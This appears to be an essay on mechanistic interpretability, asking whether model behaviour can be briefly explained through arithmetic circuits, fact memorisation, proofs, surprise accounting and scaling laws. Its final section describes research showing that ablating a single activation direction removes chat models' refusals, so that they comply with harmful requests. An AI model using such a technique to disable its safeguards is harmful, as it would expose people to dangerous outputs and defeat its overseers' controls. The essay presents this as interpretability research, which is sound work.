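Ameisen and colleagues found a similar division of labor when they traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a *lookup feature* for that pair, which supports results ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum with varying precision, and one of them leads to a feature for sums near 92. An estimate within four of the true sum is enough, because only one number that close to the estimate can end in 5.

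The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of particular features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would if the model were adding 9 and 9. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should then have produced 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. In both tests only the last digit changed, as expected, but its new value matched the prediction only in the first.

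The lookup features exist partly because of how the network is built. The input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, and the feature is active if that sum exceeds a threshold. A single feature that detected every pair of digits that makes five would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the inputs from those two pairs add up to the same total as the inputs from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the wrong pairs would activate it too. The network therefore needs narrower features first, and then a second step to combine them. Some of the mechanism's length comes from the type of network, and another design might add with fewer parts.

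In the smaller research model, Ameisen and colleagues count 2,931 features that are prominent when the model adds two-digit numbers. Most of the connections among these features made sense once the researchers knew which pairs of numbers activated each feature. As with the neurons in Llama, these thousands of features fall into a few types.

The instances do serve more than one purpose. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in astronomical tables, where it helped predict the minute at which a measurement ended, and in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its volume 36 in 1995, and the model appears to reach that year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A description of the whole model needs to list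 such a widely used rule only once. But the researchers have not explained how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, so their account of the citation is less complete than their account of 36 + 59.

### Waves instead of rules

The thousands of rules may also be a clumsy description of something simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much as the small network did on its clock. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as more and less precise versions of that method, but they also found important features that waves don't describe, such as those for sums that start with particular digits.

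Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, went further and identified the neurons that do the rotating. They studied how Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights handles ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. To answer that question, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this rather than move six steps around a circle of months, even though it represents the months in a circle.

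The researchers showed this by transplanting part of the model's internal state from one problem to another. When they moved the state for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. The same test helped explain some mistakes. The model often got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63 percent of transplants from such questions, its internal state contained the correct sum (30 in this example), and the error came later, when the model converted the sum to a month.

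In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, do much of the adding. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the method for 6 + 8. The remainder is 0 for period 2 and 4 for periods 5 and 10. Those remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the groups with larger periods single out 14.

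Large clocks don't distinguish neighboring numbers precisely, and small clocks appear to correct for that. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that track whether a number is odd or even, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

Switching off all 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. When the researchers switched off all the neurons in that layer's MLP except these 28, accuracy was still 86 percent. Most of that drop came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers missed some neurons with long periods.

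The count of 28 neurons is not directly comparable to Nikankin and colleagues' 3,200. Feucht and colleagues left the other layers intact, and those layers also contribute to the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues counted neurons in 16 layers at once, in an earlier version of the model. The two descriptions also overlap. A neuron that follows a rule about remainders has a short period, and a response to a wide range of results can look like part of a slow wave. Sorting neurons by period can therefore turn many separate rules into a few groups that do the same thing with different periods.

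The newer account is also incomplete. To change the model's answer by adjusting the waves, Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times their natural size. They did not study how the model converts 14 into February, and they do not claim that other models add the same way. But the work gives a good reason to treat "bag of heuristics" as the best description researchers had in 2024, and to expect that some of the behavior it covers will turn out to have a shorter description.

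### Facts with nothing in between

Arithmetic can be compressed because every sum follows from the same rule, but most facts about people do not follow from any rule. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind argue that this limits what anyone can learn about how a model recalls such facts. They studied how a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights names the sports of 1,500 athletes. They found that five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, reliably turned a name into a sport, but they could not explain how the layers did this.

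They start by defining a task as *pure memorization* if knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others, beyond showing which answers are common. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is almost no help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

Networks usually have readable intermediate steps because their inputs share useful properties. For example, an image classifier can detect edges, which help to identify many different objects. In pure memorization, no shared property is useful. Several athletes are called George, and Pythia represents this shared first name, but the name doesn't determine their sport. Anything the network computes between reading an athlete's name and outputting the sport must then be either irrelevant or an arbitrary mixture of individual cases.

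One can still describe a neuron exactly with a table that lists its value for every name, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network's output is the sum of its neurons' tables, which is another table. On this argument, a full account of the steps would be no shorter than a list of the facts and would add nothing to it.

The conclusion follows easily from the definition, so how widely it applies depends on how many real facts meet that definition. The researchers admit that their own example does not quite meet it, because the last part of a name gives some information about the sport. They call such mixed cases "memorisation with rules of thumb". With English plurals, for example, adding an "s" is usually right, but a speaker has to memorize exceptions such as "children".

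Facts can also be related to one another without following from anything else. Suppose each of a thousand people has two yes-or-no properties, each evenly split, and the two agree for 95 percent of people. Listing both properties separately takes 2,000 bits. Listing the first property and then only the exceptions to the agreement takes about 1,290. A network could save space in the same way, and researchers could look for the part of it that represents the agreement.

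The argument also rules out only meaningful steps. A network might retrieve facts in an organized way even if its intermediate states represent nothing in the world. For example, the Google DeepMind researchers suggest that each neuron could be a weak, independent predictor, and that the network could add up these predictions to get the answer. They knew of no efficient way to search through hypotheses of this kind, so their failure to find any organization is weaker evidence than their argument about meaning.

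### A short recipe for a long table

A list of unrelated facts can't be compressed. If the 1,500 athletes divide evenly among three sports, recording their sports takes about 2,400 bits, or 300 characters, in addition to the names. No method can use fewer bits on average. A million unrelated facts with a thousand possible answers each would take about ten million bits.

For this one ability, the table of athletes that describes the behavior is much shorter than a description of the 50,000 neurons that produce it. The table would become unmanageable only if it had to cover everything a model knows.

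A description of how the table works can be short however many facts it holds. The simplest version is a *Hebbian memory*, which stores each fact as a link between two lists of numbers, a key k for the question and a value v for the answer. The weights are the sum of all the links,

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ.

If every key has length 1, multiplying W by the key kⱼ returns the value vⱼ plus an unwanted term (kᵢ · kⱼ)vᵢ from every other fact i. These terms are small when the keys are nearly perpendicular, as they are in superposition.

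Transformers can use a more efficient memory of this type. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, shows how to build an MLP whose number of weights grows in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers, given suitably spread-out lists of numbers. Up to a constant factor, this is the least that information theory allows. The group's follow-up, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), gives a formula that produces the weights directly from the facts, without training, so the whole mechanism consists of that formula and the list of facts.

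A recipe shows that an MLP *can* store facts this way, but not that Pythia does. If Pythia does, the short explanation "it is a lookup table" lets us predict that the model should do no better than base rates on athletes it never read about, and that changing one entry should leave the others nearly untouched, apart from interference. As with a database, one line of the table is enough to predict one athlete's sport, but no explanation of the whole ability is much shorter than the full list.

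### Tracing an answer to the training text

The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that when the question of *how* a model recalls a fact leads nowhere, one can ask *why* it gives that answer, and look for the reason in its training text. An *influence function* estimates how an output would change if training had given one passage slightly more weight. Let f measure the output, for instance as the logarithm of an answer's probability, and let L(z) be the model's prediction loss on passage z. The estimate is

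influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the passage depends on each weight, ∇f does the same for the output, and H describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers use approximations.

If a few training passages had nearly all the influence on a model's answer, they would be a short explanation of it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports a scan of more than five million training sequences. For most of the outputs tested, the 500 highest influence scores followed a power law. Sequences with high scores were rare but accounted for a large portion of the total influence.

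Influence can be concentrated in a small fraction of the sequences and still come from too many to read. If the top 1 percent of the five million sequences had half of the influence, that would be 50,000 sequences. The measured power law covers only the top 500, so it does not show how many sequences account for a given share of the influence.

The result may also depend on the method. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey includes several other methods, such as searching the training text for passages that match the output word for word, retraining a model on different data, and tracking a model's weights during training. A verbatim match proves that a passage was available to the model, but the model might have written the same words without it. An influence estimate can give a high score to a passage that has no evident connection with the answer.

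A mechanism can be simple to describe even if its origin in the training text is not, and vice versa. A random password that appears on a single web page can't be compressed, but if a model repeats it, that page explains almost entirely why. Thousands of pages mention that Michael Jordan played basketball, and deleting any one of them would probably change nothing. A model's ability to add could come from every invoice, timetable and football score in the training text, even if 28 neurons perform most of one layer's part of the calculation.

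## Does a model's size show that its behavior cannot be briefly explained?

Stored facts and arithmetic rules can make an account long because of what a model has learned. A more general argument needs no experiments, since it starts from the size of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that researchers want a highly detailed description of a huge model that is also short enough for a person to grasp. They doubt that anyone can have both, for these reasons:

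- A model's abilities lie in its weights, which fill terabytes in today's advanced models.
- A person can grasp only a short account, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.
- If a paragraph captured the model's behavior, developers could probably have used a far simpler model.
- Developers seem to need the large model, so the paragraph probably does not exist.

They also quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed networks that recognize pedestrians. If there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

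### From a terabyte to a paragraph

A model's behavior can be described with less information than its weights contain. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior little. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, on most of the tests its developers ran. Researchers can also train a small network to imitate a large one, a process called *distillation*. The small network's weights, plus a list of the outputs on which the two differ, then describe the large network's behavior.

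These reductions are small compared with the gap, because a terabyte is a billion kilobytes. A one-terabyte model shrunk by a factor of four is still 250 million kilobytes, and even shrunk by a factor of a million it would be a megabyte, about as much text as a long novel. Two models with equal test scores may also behave differently in ways the tests don't measure.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion therefore holds for an account of everything a model does, but the facts a model stores support it better than its file size does. A list of a million unrelated facts takes millions of bits, whatever the size of the network that stores them, and a kilobyte holds only 8,000 bits.

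The conclusion does not apply to single behaviors. A terabyte has room for a billion explanations of a kilobyte each, so a model could be that large even if every behavior anyone asked about had a one-paragraph explanation. For example, "it adds correctly" predicts the smaller Llama's answers to nearly all the additions that researchers tested. If developers wanted only addition, they could replace Llama with something far smaller, such as a pocket calculator. They need the large model because they also want it to do many other things.

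Whether a short explanation works can also depend on what its reader already knows. "The network reports a pedestrian when someone is on foot in the picture" predicts a good network's answers very well if the reader can recognize a person. It doesn't help an engineer who has to write a program that starts from pixels. Hinton's remark is good evidence that nobody had found a short rule that an engineer could program. The compressed image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording mention are also evidence of this, since 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each take up 400 kilobytes. But neither shows that a person needs 400 kilobytes of information to predict what the network will report.

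### What a summary loses

Hendrycks and Hiscott grant that researchers can compress models a great deal by identifying core features, but object that compression loses the *edge cases*, unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle such inputs, and that the risks often arise there. They also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that looking for an explanation can lead people to seek general patterns and overlook exceptions.

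This objection is strong when an explanation has to be accurate in every case. Suppose a one-paragraph rule correctly predicts 99 percent of a model's answers to a million yes-or-no questions. If the exceptions follow no pattern, recording which 10,000 answers the rule gets wrong takes about 81,000 bits, or ten kilobytes, which is ten times as much space as the paragraph takes.

Rare inputs can still be simple. Researchers trained one model to favor chocolate in recipes, a behavior that few users would have noticed but that one sentence describes. An explanation can also omit details that don't matter for its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model will reveal passwords can tolerate large errors about how it judges poetry. But "it never reveals passwords" is a claim about every possible input, so high average accuracy doesn't establish it. A proof would, and some researchers have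 used the length of proofs to measure how well they understand a network.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models are right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

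The explanation of how they work is short. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy. They prove that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. Where the explanation doesn't determine what part of the model does, the program uses the worst case. A better explanation leaves fewer such parts, so it should allow a shorter calculation or a higher guaranteed accuracy. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

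The longest proof uses no explanation of the model. It runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations, and gives the exact accuracy. A much shorter proof treats the routes through the model separately and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on every such input that can be made from a four-number input while keeping its largest and last numbers, it must also be right on that four-number input. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

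Using the whole explanation reduces the count to about two million operations but lowers the guarantee to 70.2 percent. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

Taking the worst case of each part of a model separately can weaken a guarantee. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. A program that finds the lowest value of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving whatever depends only on y into one part before finding the lowest values. Without that technique, the two-million-operation proof guaranteed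 only 35 percent.

These lengths measure computation rather than reading time. A person can read the explanation in seconds, but the two million operations are about 250 times the number of weights in the model.

Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. Two groups had proposed contradictory mechanisms for networks that learned the same kind of algebraic operation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted both explanations and a new one into proofs of minimum accuracy. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for proofs of the same length.

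### Errors that add up in theory

The main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". In their models, a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, almost completely describes how strongly the head attends to each number. But the table of attention strengths is the product of several matrices. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

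The same thing happens across layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* limits the error at layer l by

errorₗ ≤ K · errorₗ₋₁ + new errorₗ,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23. If the errors did not grow and pointed in random directions, they would typically add up to only about 0.03.

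Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable description of why errors don't build up. If they are right, a model's mechanism might have a short, accurate explanation even though there is none for why everything else cancels. Someone predicting typical outputs can ignore what is left over after measuring that it is small, but someone who wants a guarantee has to account for it.

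Researchers have not yet produced useful proofs of this kind for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs activations at many layers at once. The paper tests the method mainly on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The limits were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the full model. Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron.

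Some of that error comes from the dictionary. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10 percent of an ordinary crosscoder's performance. Training the crosscoder to keep features from overlapping at the same neuron raised the figure to 63 percent. This is further evidence that the length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary researchers choose.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves upper bounds on SAE errors in larger models, but only for one layer at a time and for activations close to those of a given sentence. In GPT-2, the bounds were looser in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors in those layers, so the looser bounds were not due only to conservative mathematics. Retraining one SAE with the proof in mind lowered its error bound by about 90 percent. The methods do not yet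 scale well enough to extend the guarantee to the whole model.

### Counting what remains surprising

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, considers proofs too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* says it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Yet treating the digits as random gives the right estimate, and people accept it unless someone finds a pattern. ARC wants explanations of networks to work the same way, assuming that parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection and then revising the estimate.

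Such an estimate can be wrong, so ARC needed another way to score it. *Surprise accounting* adds the bits of coincidence in the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain in the behavior given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads. The table shows how the total surprise falls as someone notices more about the circuit.

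| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three in four random inputs, which explains more than half of the surprise. The remaining patterns show that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. The last gate therefore outputs TRUE if either a statement or its negation is true, which is always the case.

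The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit on its own, but it is an essential part of the best explanation. A researcher who kept only discoveries that helped substantially right away might have dropped it. This is a reason for caution when a search finds only small improvements.

The method resembles the two-part code but answers a different question. The shortest description of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which does not explain why these particular gates produce them.

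Surprise accounting also helps researchers decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection, in bits, that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This is not proof, but it gives researchers some grounds for concluding that no shorter explanation exists, rather than that they have failed to find one. Nobody knows the exact amount of selection for a trained network, though it cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights. A model's size therefore sets an upper limit on the length of explanation that ARC's standard requires, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott treat it more like a lower limit.

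### A network that fits in two kilobytes

ARC has applied this standard only to tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC spent the most time on a family of models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest of the three networks ARC describes from this family has ten weights, takes two numbers as input, and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC's explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions and shows that the network is right on nearly all of each region. The total surprise is about 40 bits, of which 14 come from checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 from comparing coefficients in four of the regions, and 22 from a close match between coefficients in the other two. ARC thinks this total plausibly equals the amount of selection during training, and counts the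 network as fully understood.

ARC says it more or less understands a network with 32 weights. The next one it studied in depth has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its sixteen neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy well.

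The network's 432 weights take up about 1.7 kilobytes at 32 bits each. This complete record of the network is not much longer than the paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott think a person can grasp, but ARC still does not fully understand the network. A small file size does not show that a network is easy to explain, either.

The task is simple, and ARC built a network by hand that gets 99 percent right. It has 22 neurons, more than the trained network, but people know what each one does. This shows that the task has a solution people can understand, though the trained network may not use it. Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade network, and the handmade network doesn't explain the trained network's mistakes.

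### Scoring dictionaries in bits

Researchers can apply description length to large models if they settle for describing activations instead of explaining outputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes several meanings of "simple", including the number of parts in an explanation and the number of bits needed to write it down. Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to use few parts. Ayonrinde and other colleagues have proposed scoring SAEs in bits instead.

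The two scores can differ on how finely to divide a feature. Suppose an SAE has one entry for dogs, and a larger version replaces it with 64 entries for different breeds, all equally common. A mention of a dog still activates only one entry, but identifying the breed takes six more bits. By the bit count, the division is worthwhile only if it reduces the reconstruction error enough to save those six bits elsewhere. Counting only active entries can therefore favor ever larger dictionaries, even when the extra entries add more bits than they save.

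According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, scoring by description length prevented unwanted splitting of features, gave a principled way to choose a dictionary's size, and made the resulting explanation unique. Ayonrinde helped develop the method, so this is not an independent assessment. The score also covers only the activations an SAE describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some dictionary entries may have little effect on what a model writes, so a dictionary could score well partly by describing things that don't matter to the output. They consider the right measure of simplicity an open question.

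### Short rules with costly consequences

An account can be very short and still take a lot of computation to use, like the program that rebuilds AlphaZero's weights only by repeating its training. Another example is the rule to start with the number 3, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by some enormous number, and repeat this a billion times. The rule fits in a sentence, but if the enormous number is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows how to find the result without going through the steps.

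A system is *computationally irreducible* if no simplified model can predict its future state without going through the steps in between. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from November 2022, argues that advanced AI systems will plausibly be irreducible once they interact with a complicated environment. The most efficient way to predict such a system's behavior would then be to run it in that exact environment, and even an accurate reading of its circuits would offer no shortcut. The post compares interpretability to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain, and attributes that project's failure to irreducibility.

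In the comments on the post, one researcher replied that irreducibility rules out only detailed predictions. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether a model is still in training, and learn something important from it without predicting any particular sentence. Another commenter objected that the same argument would apply to people, who are at least as complicated, yet we predict them quite well from their goals and habits.

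The post's author largely accepted these points, and the post itself allows for rough predictions of limited scope. The remaining claim was that researchers would not extract useful facts from a model's internals quickly enough. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns how hard explanations are to find, not whether they exist. The comparison with the brain is also weak evidence, since networks are far easier to experiment on. The author offers no proof that AI systems are irreducible.

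ARC has since shown that shortcuts exist for one question about one kind of network, the average output of an MLP over random inputs. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and taking the mean. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate the average from the weights without running the network. The algorithm tracks an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

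But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Their activations roughly follow bell curves, so a short description of the distribution is enough to estimate the average output. Training can make particular departures from those curves important, and ARC's algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that calculating an estimate from the mechanism can always do at least as well as any other method, provided that the calculation can use the history of how training selected the weights. ARC would consider just matching sampling on its 432-weight network a major breakthrough.

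In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says that nobody can calculate from the weights of GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, how often it will solve randomly generated mathematics problems. The director thinks it very likely that every such computational result has a good explanation, meaning one whose predictions approximately match experiment. Such an explanation need not be short, or even readable by a person. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically, by a search like the one that trains the model. The director thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

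## Would a science of large models look more like meteorology than circuit analysis?

ARC hopes to calculate how often a model will succeed without working out each answer, much as a forecaster estimates the chance of rain without tracking individual raindrops. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the study of large models as a whole to move in that direction. In their essay for AI Frontiers, they class AI models with the weather, living bodies and minds as *complex systems*, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists seldom explain such systems from the smallest parts upward. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists add up what each neuron contributes to a thought. A driver who takes one of two adjacent parking spaces often can't explain why, because too many small influences affected the choice.

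Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore advise researchers to start with regularities that hold across the whole model. This amounts to looking for *coarse variables*, which summarize many small parts and let researchers make predictions without tracking each one, as pressure does for the molecules of a gas. If a model has good coarse variables, some of its behaviors could have short explanations even though their full mechanisms have millions of parts.

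### Weaver and Hayek

The mathematician Warren Weaver made a related argument in *Science and Complexity* (1948). Physicists had long been able to calculate the paths of one, two or three billiard balls. They could also deal with millions, because the motions are so irregular that averages become reliable. Weaver called problems of this second kind *disorganized complexity*.

Weaver thought that many important problems fit neither method. When an evening primrose opens or the price of wheat rises, a sizable number of factors depend on one another in an organized way, and averaging over them destroys the organization that matters. He called this *organized complexity* and hoped that computers and mixed teams of specialists would make progress on it.

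Like a primrose, a trained network seems to have parts that depend on one another. Training arranges them to work together, and some back up or cancel others. The bell curve that describes 10,000 independent contributions gives badly wrong answers once the contributions share even a weak common influence. So averages may describe a network poorly even when it is large.

*The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that a theory of organized complexity can make *pattern predictions*. It may predict what kind of outcome will occur, and rule out other kinds, without predicting any single event. The theory of evolution, for example, does not predict which species will appear next. But if people cut a hind paw off every dog for several generations and puppies were then born without that paw, this would be strong evidence against the theory.

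Some findings about language models are already of this type. Nikankin and colleagues found five types of arithmetic rule in Llama. They could use these to predict which neurons to switch off to spoil an answer, but not which sums the model would get wrong. Hayek would have accepted the prediction about neurons as a scientific result, since it could have turned out false, but it would not satisfy someone who needs to know whether the model will get a particular sum right.

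### What forecasters actually do

Weather forecasting resembles the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend less than they suggest. As Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet describe in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), forecasters start from physical equations that relate wind, pressure, temperature, density and moisture, and determine how each changes. The equations fit on a page, but nobody can solve them exactly for the whole atmosphere, so a computer divides the air into cells and advances every cell a few minutes at a time.

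The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses a grid with about 9 kilometers between points and 137 levels, which makes roughly 900 million cells. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the computer cannot represent them one by one. It estimates their average effect from the cell's temperature, moisture and wind, a method meteorologists call *parametrization*.

Small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly, so the center also runs the calculation about 50 times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in London on Thursday in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 70 percent. According to Bauer and colleagues, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier.

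Forecasters model the mechanism of the weather without tracking individual molecules. They can leave the molecules out because collisions erase each one's history almost at once, so a few averages are enough to predict what a small volume of air will do next. At the scale of molecules, air is a case of disorganized complexity, and physicists can explain why averages such as pressure and temperature work. Fronts and storms are organized, and they appear at a larger scale, where forecasters calculate them step by step.

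The laws of weather are short, but working out their consequences takes a lot of computation, as with repeated squaring, which nobody can shortcut. The calculation replaces about 10⁴⁴ molecules with a few billion numbers, still far too many for a person to read. People instead read a sentence such as "a cold front will cross on Thursday", which explains the rain well because the laws behind it are known.

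Several parts of this method carry over to networks, and some work better there. Researchers know a network's equations exactly and can record its starting state without measurement error. They can run an ensemble by asking the same question in 50 wordings. Parametrization also has a rough counterpart. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of a sparse autoencoder's error much more accurately than the error itself, so a simplified model could treat the missing part as noise of a known size.

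But nobody has a set of variables that summarizes a network the way pressure and temperature summarize air, and no argument like the one from molecular collisions guarantees that such a set exists. Lillicrap and Kording raised the same problem about summarizing a brain. The physical laws governing air are also the same in every storm, whereas each new model has new weights, so a coarse variable that works in one model may be useless in its successor.

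### Prediction without a law

Meteorologists can now make a forecast without solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Since 2023, neural networks trained on past weather have rivaled physics-based models on many measures, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular operation in 2025. Such a network predicts well, but it is another system that nobody can briefly explain.

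The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of artificial orbits generated with Newton's laws. The transformer predicted future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to output the forces between the bodies, its answers implied different laws of gravitation for different subsets of the data. It had apparently learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the solar systems it had seen.

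The article compares this with the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles added to circles, which predicted the planets' motions well for a thousand years. Newton's theory was barely more accurate at first, according to The Transmitter. Its advantage was that the same law also covered falling apples and the tides. Likewise, a coarse law for language models that fits past behavior isn't an explanation unless it also predicts what would happen under changed conditions.

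### Scaling laws

The most accurate coarse laws that researchers have for language models are scaling laws, which predict a model's average loss from its size and the amount of text it reads. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

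where N is the number of weights and D the number of fragments in the training text.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, as the formula predicts. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion fragments, and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion. Later researchers found that other constants fit the published data better, so the exact values are unreliable, but the approach has continued to work. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

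These laws are closer to climate statistics than to a weather forecast. The average loss covers millions of fragments of text and does not determine what a model will write in reply to any one prompt, or even whether a given ability will improve. The GPT-4 report describes a test in which models judge whether a past bet was wise. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly everything right, although its average loss had followed the curve.

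### Directions across many neurons

For particular behaviors, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*. Hendrycks helped develop the method with Zou, Phan and colleagues, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced its name. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as whether they ask the model to answer honestly or dishonestly. They record the activations for both prompts and find the direction that best separates them. To measure the property on a new prompt, they calculate how far the activations point along that direction. To change the model's behavior, they add the direction to the activations or subtract it. The AI Frontiers essay lists honesty, resistance to attacks and the removal of dangerous knowledge among the uses but gives no figures.

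The results for refusal are clearer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). When they removed one direction from a model's activations, it complied with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. When they added the direction, it refused harmless ones. Refusal covers requests about everything from poisons to fraud, yet it depended on a single quantity. This is a short explanation of the last step, where the model refuses, but it doesn't explain how the model works out that a request is harmful, which may take thousands of features.

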